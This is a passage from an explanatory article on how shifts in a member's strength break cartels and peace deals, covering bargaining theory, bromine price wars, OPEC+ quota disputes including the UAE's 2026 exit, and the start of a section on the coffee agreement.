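The prospect of future dealings does little to keep the peace if one side can eliminate the other, because the victim cannot retaliate. Fearon compares the situation to two gunmen who would both rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. A cartel, by contrast, can still punish a cheat the next month.

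An advantage from striking first makes such a contest more dangerous, even if neither side is growing. A side that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to strike first, which shifts power to the rival. Powell shows that two very patient sides will fight if this advantage is large enough compared with the damage from fighting. If a fight destroys a fifth of what is at stake, they will fight when striking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points.

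A concession can also shift power, for example if it hands over a mountain pass. The declining side may refuse a small demand because granting it would make the next one harder to resist. Fearon showed in 1996 that this fear does not lead to a fight if each small concession changes the balance only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. In Powell's version, where a fight destroys a fifth of the stakes, a fight becomes certain only if a single concession raises the other side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points. Market share could shift power in a cartel in the same way if larger sales pay for new plants, but a few extra customers would rarely change a firm's strength so abruptly.

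Powell also describes a reason to fight that requires no shift in power. If a side must keep paying to deter its rival, a fight that removes the rival may be cheaper in the long run. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war.

### Why does the rising side not limit its own growth?

A rising side that expects its growth to provoke a fight has a reason to grow less. In the example, suppose it could irreversibly cap its future chance of winning at 0.5 rather than let it reach 0.8. Waiting would then be worth up to 6.4 to the declining side, which would no longer have to fight. The rising side could expect at least 3.6, compared with 2 from a fight today.

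Chadefaux (2011) modeled this possibility in *Bargaining over power*. In each of two periods, one state proposes how to divide both territory and the military resources that determine each state's chance of winning a war in the next period. The other state accepts or fights. Chadefaux proved that with complete information they never fight, however large the shift in power would otherwise have been. By giving up resources now, the rising state removes its reason to demand better terms later.

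States have made agreements of this kind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of five powers and led to the destruction of 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community, founded in 1951, placed French and German production of coal and steel, both essential for war, under a common authority. Chadefaux calls it partly an "institutionalized cartel".

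He suspects that such restraint is more common than the record shows, because a state that expects a hostile reaction may never begin to arm. This is plausible but hard to test, since a state that holds back out of caution looks much like one that never wanted to expand.

Chadefaux also describes several cases in which a state cannot limit its strength or would lose too much by doing so. Some sources of strength are hard to give up in the right amount. A state cannot hand over its military experience, and it cannot acquire half of its first nuclear weapon. He considers knowledge and morale a less serious obstacle, because they usually need material resources to have an effect, and states can limit those resources instead. Likewise, a firm whose advantage is a cheaper production method could agree to limit the size of its plants, even though it cannot unlearn the method.

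Other difficulties arise when the same asset provides both benefits and strength, as territory or economic growth can. The rising side then has to give up something it values to reassure its rival. Chadefaux finds that this can lead to war if the two sides are not equally patient. The risk is greatest when the declining side is patient and the rising side is not. A patient declining side wants large concessions now to protect its later position, while an impatient rising side puts little value on the future gains it would get in return.

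A third party can also make restraint too damaging. If a state disarms to reassure one neighbour, it becomes weaker against all the others, and this may harm it more than fighting the first neighbour would. A cartel member that agrees not to build a plant faces a similar problem if companies outside the cartel are expanding.

Leaders may also be unable to get their own country to accept restraint. In 1930 an assassin attacked the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, whose government had signed a naval treaty that many on the right considered a betrayal. Even a leader who can make such an agreement cannot guarantee that a successor will honour it.

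Restraint is also hard to verify. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in power result from military investment rather than economic growth. If investment is fully visible, the threat of a preventive war deters it and peace lasts. If a state can hide its investment, it may try to finish a weapon before its rivals find out. Rivals who suspect this may attack without conclusive evidence. By the same reasoning, cartel members would probably find it easier to agree on limits to large plants, which are hard to hide, than on limits to research that might lower a firm's costs.

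A declining side also has options between accepting its rival's growth and starting a war. *Hedging for Better Bets* models a declining state that does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. Limited containment reduces what a hostile rival can gain by pretending to be friendly, so the declining state can trust cooperative behaviour more. In the model, even a large shift in power leads to preventive war only if the declining state knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. This result is less reassuring for cartel members, who already know that each of them wants a larger share of the same profits.

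## Have real cartels collapsed because one member pulled ahead?

The theory of commitment problems predicts that a cartel is more likely to break down when one member's alternative to the agreement improves. This is hard to test on real cartels because researchers usually know when a cartel ended but seldom know its members' costs. The best-documented case, in the bromine industry, fits the prediction fairly well. Studies of large samples of cartels give it weaker support and more often attribute breakdown to companies outside the cartel.

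### How cartels end

Cartels in the nineteen industries that Levenstein and Suslow surveyed in 2006 lasted a median of six years. The average was 14 years because a few, such as the De Beers diamond cartel, survived for many decades.

The survey also summarises James Griffin's study of 54 international cartels from 1888 to 1984. Cheating or disagreement over market shares helped to end a third of them, and entrants or substitute products also helped to end a third. Griffin judged technological change decisive in four cases: rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate, but even these may not have involved a member pulling ahead. In nitrate, the change was presumably the manufacture of nitrogen compounds from air, which let chemical companies compete with Chile's mines.

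In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010), Levenstein and Suslow analysed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of seven.

| What ended the cartel | Number of cartels | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation that grew out of another case | 13 | 8.8 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
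| Other investigations, including those begun by whistleblowers | 29 | 8.2 |
| Member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Growth of producers outside the cartel | 7 | 6.4 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Levenstein and Suslow count an amnesty application as a breakdown from within, because the member that applies has decided it no longer wants the agreement. In the laminated tubes cartel, one firm applied because it wanted to enter the American market and the agreement kept it out. A breakdown that happens because a member has outgrown its share can therefore appear in the record as an antitrust case.

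They then estimated how various conditions changed a cartel's yearly risk of breaking down from within. The risk was 3.4 times as high when at least one member earned too little to cover its interest payments, but market interest rates had no measurable effect. The risk was 86 per cent lower for cartels that had agreed in advance how to compensate members for lost sales, and about four times as high for cartels that retaliated against cheats. The compensation and retaliation results don't prove cause and effect, since members who trust each other are more likely to set up a compensation scheme and less likely to need retaliation.

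The finding on interest payments is evidence about a member that falls behind. A firm close to bankruptcy needs money immediately and may not survive long enough for the others to punish it for cheating. Its stronger rivals may also prefer driving it out of business to sharing the market with it.

Levenstein and Suslow had no measure of cost differences. The closest substitute in their data is the exchange rate, because a weaker dollar lowers an American member's costs relative to a German member's. Exchange-rate changes had no detectable effect on the risk of breakdown. This is only weak evidence that cartels can survive a shift in relative costs, because the study had to use the same index of the dollar's value for every cartel, and because members can all see a currency move and may expect it to reverse.

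Earlier work suggests that unequal costs matter. Griffin and Paul Eckbo both found that cartels raised prices more when their members had similar costs, though this concerns how well a cartel works rather than how long it lasts. American macaroni makers could not collude even when a federal law allowed industries to fix prices from 1933 to 1935. Barbara Alexander attributed their failure to unequal costs, which made the best cartel price for the large, efficient firms very different from the best price for the small ones.

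### Cartels missing from the samples

Most modern samples contain only cartels that the authorities caught. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) covers more than 500 American cartels, all prosecuted by the Department of Justice. A cartel that falls apart within months may never attract attention, and firms too unequal to agree on terms never form one. If inequality causes early failure, these samples will understate its effect.

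Prosecution also hides how a cartel would otherwise have ended. Investigators stopped 49 of the 81 international cartels, and some of those 49 might later have broken up over market shares. Historical case studies have a different bias because they depend on surviving records, which successful cartels are more likely to leave.

Changes in enforcement make average durations hard to compare. The 42 international cartels in Levenstein and Suslow's earlier sample, from the 1990s, lasted about five years on average, compared with 8.1 years in their later one. Cartels did not necessarily become more stable between the two samples. Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang showed that tougher enforcement destroys the weakest cartels first, so the ones that authorities discover soon afterwards tend to be older. Competition Policy International's *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* also cautions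 that the usual estimate of five to eight years rests partly on old data.

A cartel can survive the departure of a member. In a thesis on cartel membership, Havell found that cartels with more firms joining and leaving had a lower risk of breakdown. Small firms in large cartels were the most likely to join and leave. A cartel can probably survive losing a small firm more easily than losing a large one that has just cut its costs.

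### How a cheaper process undoes a deal

In the earlier example, buyers take 10 − p units at a price of p dollars. Two firms with costs of $4 a unit would agree to charge $7, sell three units between them and earn $4.50 each. Suppose a new process then lowers one firm's cost to $2. With half the market, that firm would earn $7.50 at the old price, or $8 at its new preferred price of $6. It can earn about $12 by charging just under its rival's cost and taking the whole market, so it does better without the agreement.

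A much smaller improvement can have the same effect. If the innovator's unit cost is c, it earns 1.5(7 − c) from its half of the old agreement and 6(4 − c) from competing. These are equal at c = 3, so competition is the better choice if the new process costs less than $3 a unit. At $3.50, the old terms are still better than competition, but the discount factor needed to sustain them rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

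An innovation is drastic if the innovator's monopoly price is below its rivals' costs. No innovation could be drastic in this example, because even a firm with no costs would want to charge $5, and its rival can produce for $4. If both firms had started with costs of $7, an innovation that cut one firm's costs to $2 would have been drastic. The innovator would charge $6 and earn $16 whether or not its rival cooperated, so it would have no use for a cartel.

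After a smaller innovation, the firms can still gain by agreeing on new terms. If the old deal breaks down and no new one replaces it, the innovation alone cannot explain the failure.

As the first section showed, the prospect of an innovation can weaken a cartel before any member achieves it. *Technology licensing and Collusion* (Sen, Minocha and Dutta, 2023) describes a model by Miyagiwa in which two equal firms can avoid this problem by agreeing to share their discoveries, because sharing keeps them equal.

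### The bromine price wars

If a firm claims that its costs have fallen, its rivals may not believe it, and then they have no reason to give up market share. Levenstein (1996), in *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, explains how a price war can convince them.

Suppose that in the example a firm believed to have a cost of $2 would win three quarters of the market at a price of $6. A firm whose cost was still $4 would earn $6 a period from that share instead of $4.50, so it might be tempted to pretend that its cost had fallen to $2. It would have to charge just under $4 and earn nothing until its rival gave way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bluff would be profitable if the price war lasted two periods but not if it lasted three. A firm whose cost really had fallen to $2 would earn $12 a period during the war, so it could wait.

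Bromine producers in the United States and Europe colluded for most of the thirty years before the First World War. Levenstein used their agreements and letters to trace the causes of six price wars.

| Price war | What set it off | Fall in price | Length in weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1886–87 | German producers tried to force American firms out of Europe | 6% | 22 |
| 1888 | German producers believed American firms were exporting to Europe | 4% | 12 |
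| 1891–92 | The American pool expired and its members disputed new terms | 39% | 82 |
| 1902 | Dow signed with distributors outside the pool | 43% | 6 |
| 1903 | Dow tried to raise the price and the pool's distributors refused | 0% | 21 |
| 1905–08 | Dow entered Europe and German producers responded | 57% | 201 |

The last price war came after the industry had adopted mass production. Dow kept its prices low for almost four years, and its competitors, who had doubted that its costs were low, came to accept that they were. The producers then reached a stable agreement, which lasted until the First World War stopped German exports.

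Dow's lower costs are a plausible cause of the war, but not the only one. The immediate dispute was over territory, because Dow had started selling in Europe. A firm with no cost advantage might also start a price war to win a larger share if it believed the others would eventually give in. Levenstein points out that without evidence of a technological change, an outside observer could not tell such a war from one that reveals a firm's lower costs.

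The war of 1891–92 shows that a quarrel over shares can become severe without a clear shift in strength. ICIS's *Herbert Dow, founder of Dow Chemical, took on competitors* (2008) reports that Dow founded Midland Chemical in 1890 to make bromine by his own process. The company fired him for refusing to deal with the American pool, and his replacement cooperated with it. Levenstein lists only the pool's expiry and the dispute over its new terms as the cause of the war, although the timing would also fit a cost shock from Dow's process.

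In *Price Wars and the Stability of Collusion*, Levenstein (1997) attributes two of the six price wars, those of 1888 and 1902, mainly to members' inability to monitor one another. She concludes that the more severe wars were part of a bargaining process in which firms tried to force a new division of the gains. The cartel kept its power over prices despite these conflicts. Levenstein found that the average real price of potassium bromide, a bromine product, was higher in cooperative periods than in other periods, both before and after Dow entered the market.

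The outcome also depended on conditions that other industries lacked. Levenstein notes that the bromine producers had less debt than many mass producers of the time, which made them more patient, and that they could divide the market along national borders. In many American industries, long price wars ended only when the competitors merged.

### When an outsider pulls ahead

In two of the modern cartels, firms outside the cartel upset the agreement. The methionine cartel sold an amino acid used in animal feed. Monsanto refused to join and expanded with a new liquid version, until the cartel had little effect on the price.

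One member, Rhône-Poulenc, told the European Commission about the methionine cartel in 1999. It was already under indictment for fixing vitamin prices and wanted a lighter penalty, so Monsanto's success cannot fully explain its decision. But Rhône-Poulenc did not mention a second cartel, in methylglucamine, in which it and one other company controlled the whole world market. Levenstein and Suslow explain the difference by noting that the methylglucamine cartel was still making money and the methionine cartel was not.

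The vitamin B6 cartel lost its market faster. Chinese producers raised their share of world sales from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members abandoned the cartel the following year. Lower costs may explain this growth, but any outsider that could expand would also have profited from the cartel's high price.

### Sharing a new process or revising the shares

A cartel can survive a member's innovation if the innovator licenses it to the others. In the example, a licence would give both firms a cost of $2, and each would earn $8 a period if they split sales equally at a price of $6. The innovator could earn $12 without a deal, so it would want a fee of at least $4 a period. Its rival could pay up to $8 and still do no worse than under competition.

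If the rival pays the whole fee in advance, the licence also makes cheating easier to deter. With equal costs, the discount factor needed to sustain the price falls from 0.8 to 0.5. But the rival takes a considerable risk, because if the agreement later collapses, it will have paid for a process that earns it nothing.

This result assumes that firms compete on price. Sen and colleagues find that when firms choose quantities instead, a licence helps collusion if the original cost gap is small and hinders it if the gap is large. In their model, a large gap makes collusion easier than a moderate one, and a licence removes that advantage.

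Some patent licences have included price agreements. General Electric licensed its tungsten-filament lamp patents to Westinghouse on condition that Westinghouse follow General Electric's prices, and the US Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1926.

Other cartels have made room for new capacity. Levenstein and Suslow report that the potash cartels, which began in 1877, admitted new producers without interrupting cooperative pricing. These cartels had between three and thirty members at different times, and individual agreements lasted from one to twenty years. Norwegian cement makers invested in more capacity when their cartel raised its price, and their joint sales agency protected that price by exporting the surplus.

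These cases show that a cartel can survive growth, but they do not closely parallel the bromine case. A new mine or a larger plant adds to the industry's capacity but does not necessarily give its owner lower costs than other producers.

### Do cartels slow innovation?

If members of a cartel innovate less, they are less likely to pull ahead of one another. They may innovate less because they gain less from it. In the example, a firm in a competitive market with equal costs earns nothing, so a process that lowers its cost to $2 is worth $12 a period. A cartel member already earns $4.50, so the same process adds $7.50 if the member then competes, or about $9.50 if it can bargain for the $14 calculated in the section on unequal costs.

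An outsider has no cartel profit to lose, so it would gain the full $12. A cartel may therefore weaken only its members' reasons to innovate. Jonathan Baker argued in 1995 that cartel members are less likely than new entrants to adopt innovations, and that this gives outsiders another reason to enter.

The best evidence on innovation comes from George Symeonidis's study of what happened after a 1956 law led most British cartels to abandon their agreements. Competition increased, but the number of innovations in research-intensive industries did not change. This result may not apply to cartels that also restrict investment. Symeonidis argues that the British cartels did not collude on investment, whereas some European steel cartels agreed on how much their members could invest and in what.

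Researchers disagree about how cartels affect productivity. Several studies attribute Britain's slow growth in the twentieth century to cartels, while Steven Webb credits German steel cartels with raising investment and productivity.

Some cartels have tried to keep technology from outsiders. In Levenstein and Suslow's sample of 81 cartels, 36 per cent took action to exclude competitors, in some cases by refusing to license technology. American prosecutors accused members of the graphite electrodes cartel of agreeing to restrict other companies' access to manufacturing technology. An outsider can still develop its own product, as Monsanto did.

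## Why did OPEC's quota disputes follow changes in production capacity?

Five governments founded the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) in 1960. Since 2016 its members have set output together with Russia and other exporters as OPEC+. OPEC's quota disputes are unusually easy to follow because ministers do much of their arguing in public. Angola and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have left after such disputes, Angola when its production capacity was falling and the UAE when its capacity was growing.

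### Baselines and cuts

Each OPEC+ member has a baseline, a reference level of output from which ministers subtract a cut, as MEES (2025), an energy newsletter, explains. If every member takes the same percentage cut r, a member with baseline b gets a quota of

b × (1 − r).

OPEC members have more reason to fight over their baselines than over the size of a cut. Suppose the baselines total 40 million barrels a day, one member's is 4 million, and the cut is 5 per cent, so that member may produce 3.8 million. If ministers deepened the cut to 6 per cent, it would lose 40,000 barrels a day, but the group would take 400,000 off the market and the higher price would make up at least some of the loss. Raising the member's baseline by 10 per cent, with the cut still at 5 per cent, would give it another 380,000 barrels a day. If the group's total stayed the same, the other members would have to give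 up that amount without getting a higher price in return. The new baseline would also carry over into later rounds of cuts.

A member can benefit from a baseline above what it can produce, because it can agree to cuts it doesn't have to make. In October 2026 Russia produced 8.4 million barrels a day against a quota of almost 10 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets*. Russia could have accepted a 10 per cent cut to its quota without pumping any less.

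### The reserve revisions of the 1980s

In the 1980s members argued over quotas partly in terms of reserves, the oil in the ground that they could expect to recover. Between 1984 and 1988 five of them raised their stated reserves by 237 billion barrels in total. Oil & Gas Journal's *Market gives OPEC opportunity to improve oil reserves data* lists the increases:

| Country | Year | Increase in stated reserves (billion barrels) |
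|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | 1984 | 26 |
| UAE | 1986 | 64 |
| Iran | 1986 | 34 |
| Iraq | 1987 | 28 |
| Saudi Arabia | 1988 | 85 |

These countries may have reported larger reserves because they wanted larger quotas, which at the time depended partly on reserves. *Estimated Oil Reserves, Selected OPEC Countries, 1980-1991* notes that nobody had discovered significant new fields and that oil prices were falling. But it dates the Saudi increase to 1990 and says Iraq's reserves doubled to 100 billion barrels in 1988, so the exact order of events is uncertain.

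The timing of the quota disputes fits the changes in production capacity. In October 1986 Kuwait and Saudi Arabia demanded larger quotas, and Kuwait's oil minister refused to postpone the question, according to the newspaper report *Oil's big two want quotas up*. Iraq, which was at war with Iran, rejected a quota of 1.4 million barrels a day because it was about 800,000 below Iran's. Iraq and Iran were then each producing about 2.2 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OPEC Ministers Meet Privately to Put Lid on Production*.

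It is less clear that higher reserve figures won any member a larger quota. Iraq returned to the quota system in late 1988, when the other members offered it 2.64 million barrels a day, the same as Iran. That settlement reflected the two countries' rivalry and similar output more than any reserve formula. Saudi Arabia announced the largest increase in reserves, but the quota agreement of July 1990 left its share unchanged at 25 per cent.

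Quota-seeking is therefore a plausible motive for the revisions, though the evidence is circumstantial. The earlier estimates may have been too low, and a government can publish a correct figure at a politically convenient time. A similar episode in 2010 makes the quota explanation more convincing. Iraq had no quota at the time, but its output was about to grow and the other members would soon want to limit it. Oil & Gas Journal's *OPEC's reserves reflect politics* reports that Iraq raised its stated reserves from 115 to 143 billion barrels, and that within days Iran raised its own from 138 to 150 billion. Neither increase came from newly discovered oil, according to World Politics Review's *Iran Turns to OPEC to Defuse Iraqi ‘Oil Threat’*.

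A member could also support its claim to a larger quota by pumping more oil. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that Kuwait and the UAE exceeded their quotas in 1990 partly to press for shares that matched their large reserves. The UAE also objected to its baseline because its quota rested largely on Abu Dhabi's production, although Dubai, another emirate, was now producing more.

Iraq responded to this overproduction with a military threat, which no firm could make. According to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992), 30,000 Iraqi troops on the Kuwaiti border helped Iraq dictate the agreement of July 1990. Kuwait cut its output, while the UAE was allowed a higher quota of 1.5 million barrels a day. Iraq still invaded Kuwait the following month.

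### Angola, a declining member

Angola decided in December 2023 to leave OPEC after 16 years as a member. Its oilfields were ageing, investment was low, and it had produced less than its quota for years. At a meeting in mid-2023, the other members lowered the quotas of Angola and Nigeria, which had the same problem, according to The Ghana Report's *New OPEC Plan Sets Off a Global Race for Spare Capacity*. Angola had asked for a higher quota than it got.

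Angola could not fill its quota, so the quota did not restrict it, but a lower one might have stopped it from raising output if investment recovered. Angola also had little to lose by leaving, because the other members kept restraining their output and it could go on selling at the price they supported. Its departure destroyed very little of what the members were dividing, unlike the fights in Powell's models.

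Earlier departures also involved weak producers. *On the issue of OPEC behavior* (Gutiérrez-Hita and Remez-Tseulosova, 2015) links the exits of Gabon and Indonesia to falling production, and Ecuador's exit to production that grew more slowly than OPEC's total.

In one model, a cartel of three countries with low, medium and high costs divides output to minimise total production costs. This gives the high-cost country a small quota. If its costs are more than 41 per cent above the medium-cost country's, and the low-cost country's are equally far below, the high-cost country earns less in the cartel than it would if all three competed.

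Leaving is even more attractive if the other members stay together, as they did after Angola left. In the same model with equal costs, a country that leaves alone earns about 12 per cent more than it did inside if the other two keep colluding. It is harder to explain why members stay, as Nigeria did. In February 2026 Nigeria was pumping 1.55 million barrels a day, slightly more than its target for March.

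### The UAE, a rising member

The UAE spent heavily on new capacity. Its capacity grew from under 4 million barrels a day in 2020 to 4.85 million by 2024, with a target of 5 million by 2027, according to Flowers, Gelder and colleagues in *UAE’s exit rattles OPEC’s grip on the oil market*. Its baseline rose more slowly. OPEC+ talks stalled in 2021 because the UAE wanted a higher baseline, and a compromise eventually raised it from 3.17 million to 3.5 million barrels a day, starting in May 2022. In 2024 the UAE won a further increase of 300,000 barrels a day, according to S&P Global's *UAE, OPEC's third largest producer, charts new course outside bloc* (2026).

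By early 2026 the UAE's quota was about 3.4 million barrels a day. This was below its capacity, but estimates of that capacity differ. The UAE's own figure is 4.85 million, while the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated 4.2 million for 2025 in *UAE’s exit from OPEC+ reduced the group’s share of crude oil production* (2026). The table compares these figures with Saudi Arabia's. Both countries' quotas are for March 2026, as listed by Halabi, Itayim and Calik, journalists at the energy news service Argus.

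| Million barrels a day | Quota | Capacity | Quota as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, its own capacity figure | 3.41 | 4.85 | 70% |
| UAE, EIA figure | 3.41 | 4.2 | 81% |
| Saudi Arabia, EIA figure | 10.10 | 11.6 | 87% |

On either estimate, the UAE's quota was more restrictive than Saudi Arabia's. For its quota to reach 87 per cent of capacity, as Saudi Arabia's did, the UAE would have needed about 250,000 more barrels a day on the EIA's capacity figure, or about 810,000 more on the UAE's own figure. At $70 a barrel, the difference between these two amounts is worth about $14 billion a year.

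The quota made it hard to establish which estimate of the UAE's capacity was right. The country produced about 3.5 million barrels a day in February 2026, and it would have had to break the agreement to show that it could sustain 4.85 million.

Growing capacity also made leaving more attractive. If the UAE had produced 4.85 million barrels a day instead of 3.41 million, its revenue would have risen unless the price fell by more than 30 per cent. With a capacity of 4.2 million, the break-even price fall would have been 19 per cent, and with 3.8 million, 10 per cent. These figures ignore production costs, which are low in the UAE. Flowers and colleagues add that the UAE could withstand low prices better than most other members because it needs a lower oil price to balance its budget.

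On 28 April 2026 the UAE announced that it would leave OPEC and OPEC+ on 1 May. In the official statement, which Gulf Today (2026) printed in full, the government said it had reviewed its "current and future capacity" and that as a member it had made contributions and "even greater sacrifices".

### Was capacity the real reason?

The UAE left just as OPEC+ was preparing to address its complaint. In November 2025 the members had agreed to have outside consultants measure everyone's capacity and to use the results to set the 2027 baselines. Halabi and colleagues therefore argue that the UAE wanted flexibility more than a higher quota. But the two motives are hard to separate, because the more capacity a quota leaves idle, the more a member gains from setting its own output. Even a quota at 87 per cent of the UAE's claimed capacity would have left more than 600,000 barrels a day unused.

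The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 helps to explain the timing of the UAE's departure. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which most Gulf oil exports pass, and UAE output fell from 3.53 million barrels a day in February to 1.90 million in March. Quotas temporarily stopped mattering, and the announcement of the departure hardly moved prices. Neil Quilliam of the research institute Chatham House told the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National that the departure had always been more about "timing than intent".

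The war also limited Saudi Arabia's ability to respond, since its output had dropped from 10.88 to 7.00 million barrels a day. Dow Chemical had likewise abandoned its bromine agreement once war kept its German rivals from retaliating.

But the war alone cannot explain why only the UAE left. Iraq and Kuwait stayed, even though their output fell by more than half, compared with 46 per cent in the UAE. Unlike them, the UAE had a pipeline to the port of Fujairah, outside the strait, that can carry 1.8 million barrels a day. The UAE plans to double that capacity by 2027, according to the EIA.

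The UAE's rivalry with Saudi Arabia probably also contributed to its exit from OPEC. The two governments disagreed over Yemen, Sudan and relations with Israel, and Riyadh was competing with Abu Dhabi and Dubai to be the region's leading business centre. Sources told Halabi and colleagues that the UAE was also considering suspending its membership of the Arab League and withdrawing from the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. Neither body sets oil quotas, so this is good evidence that the exit was part of a wider political break. Daniel Sternoff of Columbia University told Axios, in *UAE leaves OPEC to pursue "accelerated" production*, that the UAE felt the United States, Israel and France had been better allies during the war than its neighbours.

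Another explanation is that the UAE expects global oil demand to peak soon. Jorge León of the consultancy Rystad Energy argues that producers with low costs then risk "leaving money on the table" by delaying sales under a quota system. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a barrel sold in ten years at today's price is worth 39 per cent of a barrel sold now, and less if the price falls.

In its statement, however, the UAE predicted sustained growth in energy demand over the medium to long term. This does not rule out León's explanation, because a government that plans to sell more oil has reason to sound optimistic. But there is no direct evidence that a forecast of falling demand drove the decision.

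The dispute over capacity began at least five years before the war, and it explains why the UAE had more to gain from leaving than most members. The war also reduced the drawbacks of leaving, and the UAE benefited less from membership because of its rivalry with Saudi Arabia. We cannot tell from a single exit whether the UAE would have left over its quota alone.

### What the exit did to OPEC+

The EIA calculates that OPEC+ produced about 46 per cent of the world's crude oil in 2025 and would have produced about 42 per cent without the UAE. For OPEC alone, the share drops from 35 to 31 per cent. The remaining OPEC+ members must now make a percentage cut about a tenth larger than before to take the same amount of oil off the market. The UAE benefits from any resulting price rise without contributing to the cut.

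OPEC+ also lost about a tenth of its capacity. The International Energy Agency, which advises oil-importing countries, had estimated the group's sustainable capacity at 48 million barrels a day, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's oil breakaway from Opec in charts* (2026).

The loss of spare capacity, which members can bring into use quickly, is proportionally greater. The EIA now expects OPEC to have 2.5 million barrels a day of spare capacity in 2027, down from an earlier forecast of 3.8 million, according to Report's *OPEC spare capacity to average 2.5M bpd in 2027, EIA says*. OPEC relies on this capacity to calm the market in a shortage, and could also use it to punish a member by flooding the market. Saudi Arabia holds most of what remains. Argus understands that Saudi officials have not given up the idea of expanding to 13 million barrels a day.

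These effects will appear in the market only gradually, because the Strait of Hormuz limited how much oil the UAE could sell in 2026. The IEA predicted in June that the UAE's output could exceed 5 million barrels a day in 2027, according to EnergyNow's *UAE’s Post‑OPEC Expansion Push to Lift Oil Output Above 5 million Bpd* (2026). The UAE has said it will add oil gradually and in line with demand, but no agreement now requires it to do so.

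### Can an independent measurement settle the baselines?

The assessment that OPEC+ approved in November 2025 measures each member's maximum sustainable capacity, which is the average output a country can reach within 90 days and then keep up for a full year, including planned maintenance. Argus' *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that an American firm would assess most members, while Russia and Venezuela, which were under sanctions, would use a non-American firm. Members could have their capacity reassessed every year.

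Three months before the war, the members chose a rule under which Iran's capacity for 2027 would equal its average production from August to October 2026. Any wartime loss of output would therefore count as a loss of capacity.

An outside measurement makes it harder for members to exaggerate their capacity, because consultants can check wells and pipelines. Reserves are easier to overstate. But members gain by building more capacity, a drawback that proportional shares also have in other cartels. The Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented this as a merit, saying "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream" (oil production). Iraq was already aiming for more than 6 million barrels a day by 2029.

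The consultants, DeGolyer and MacNaughton, had preliminary capacity estimates by November 2026, and Iraq and Kazakhstan each considered its own too low. *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026) reports that the estimate for Iraq was 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq's oil minister wrote to OPEC that the country could reach 5.2 million. Outside sources put Iraq's October output at 4.49 million, while Iraq reported nearly 4.9 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Iraq rejects OPEC review that puts oil production capacity below 5 million* (2026).

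Iraq asked for a quota of 5.9 million barrels a day, more than it claimed it could produce. Officials argued partly from need, saying that Iraq had to develop its infrastructure and support its economy, and that Saudi Arabia did not face the same pressure. Iraq's March quota of 4.27 million was 87 per cent of the consultants' capacity figure, the same ratio as Saudi Arabia's in the table above. Measuring capacity accurately cannot settle such a dispute, because the members disagree about whether capacity should determine quotas at all.

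The war added another difficulty because, as León pointed out, every country producing too little could plausibly call its shortfall temporary. Consultants can inspect a damaged oilfield, but how soon it recovers depends partly on when the fighting stops.

OPEC+ met on 29 November 2026 and postponed the decision. Its statement, quoted in Sputnik's *Several OPEC+ States to Hold Extra Consultations to Assess Output Capacity* (2026), endorsed the assessment "as a reference for determining 2027 production baselines" but allowed members that objected to continue talks with the consultants until the end of March. The group plans to set output using the new capacity figures on 6 June 2027, or earlier if market conditions permit. Delegates said existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter. If the UAE had stayed, it would therefore still have been waiting for its new baseline.

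The next day, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. Saudi Arabia had rejected Iraq's request for a higher quota, according to Gulf Times' *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (2026). Iraq's oil ministry denied any plan to leave and called its position on the assessment "purely technical", as Ya Libnan's *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, Reuters* (2026) reports. The threat may have been a bargaining move, but the UAE's departure made it more believable.

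The delay does members little harm for now. León estimates that OPEC+ will enter 2027 producing over 2 million barrels a day less than its quotas allow, according to Al-Monitor's *OPEC+ puts off contentious production capacity decision* (2026). A higher baseline would matter more to Iraq once it could export freely through Hormuz again.

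## What part did quota renegotiation play in the collapse of the coffee and tin agreements?

OPEC's members set their quotas without their customers, but the coffee and tin agreements included consuming countries, which helped to enforce them. The coffee agreement lost its quotas in July 1989, after its members failed to agree on how to divide them. Quota disputes had much less to do with the collapse of the tin agreement, which ran out of money in October 1985.

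### How the coffee agreement worked

The International Coffee Agreement took effect in 1963, and governments renewed it in 1968, 1976 and 1983. *The world coffee market and the international coffee agreement* (Pieterse and Silvis, 1988) describes the agreement as a producers' cartel that consumers supported. It reports that by the mid-1980s the agreement's 50 exporting and 25 importing members accounted for 99 per cent of world production and about 85 per cent of consumption.

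Each year the members set a total export quota and divided it among the exporters. The total then changed with an indicator price, an average of market prices for several kinds of coffee. In the 1980s the target range was $1.20 to $1.40 a pound. If the 15-day average rose above $1.40, the total quota grew by a million 60-kilogram bags, and if it fell below $1.20, the quota shrank by the same amount. Quotas lapsed if the price stayed above $1.50 for 45 days.

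Each exporter received stamps to cover its quota, and customs officers in importing member countries were supposed to turn away coffee without them. This made secret cheating harder than in most cartels, although exporters could sell as much as they liked to countries outside the agreement.

Changes in the indicator price affected the total quota but not each exporter's share of it. If the total grew by a million bags in 1983/84, Brazil could export about 285,000 more and Costa Rica about 20,000 more, regardless of which country's coffee was in short supply.

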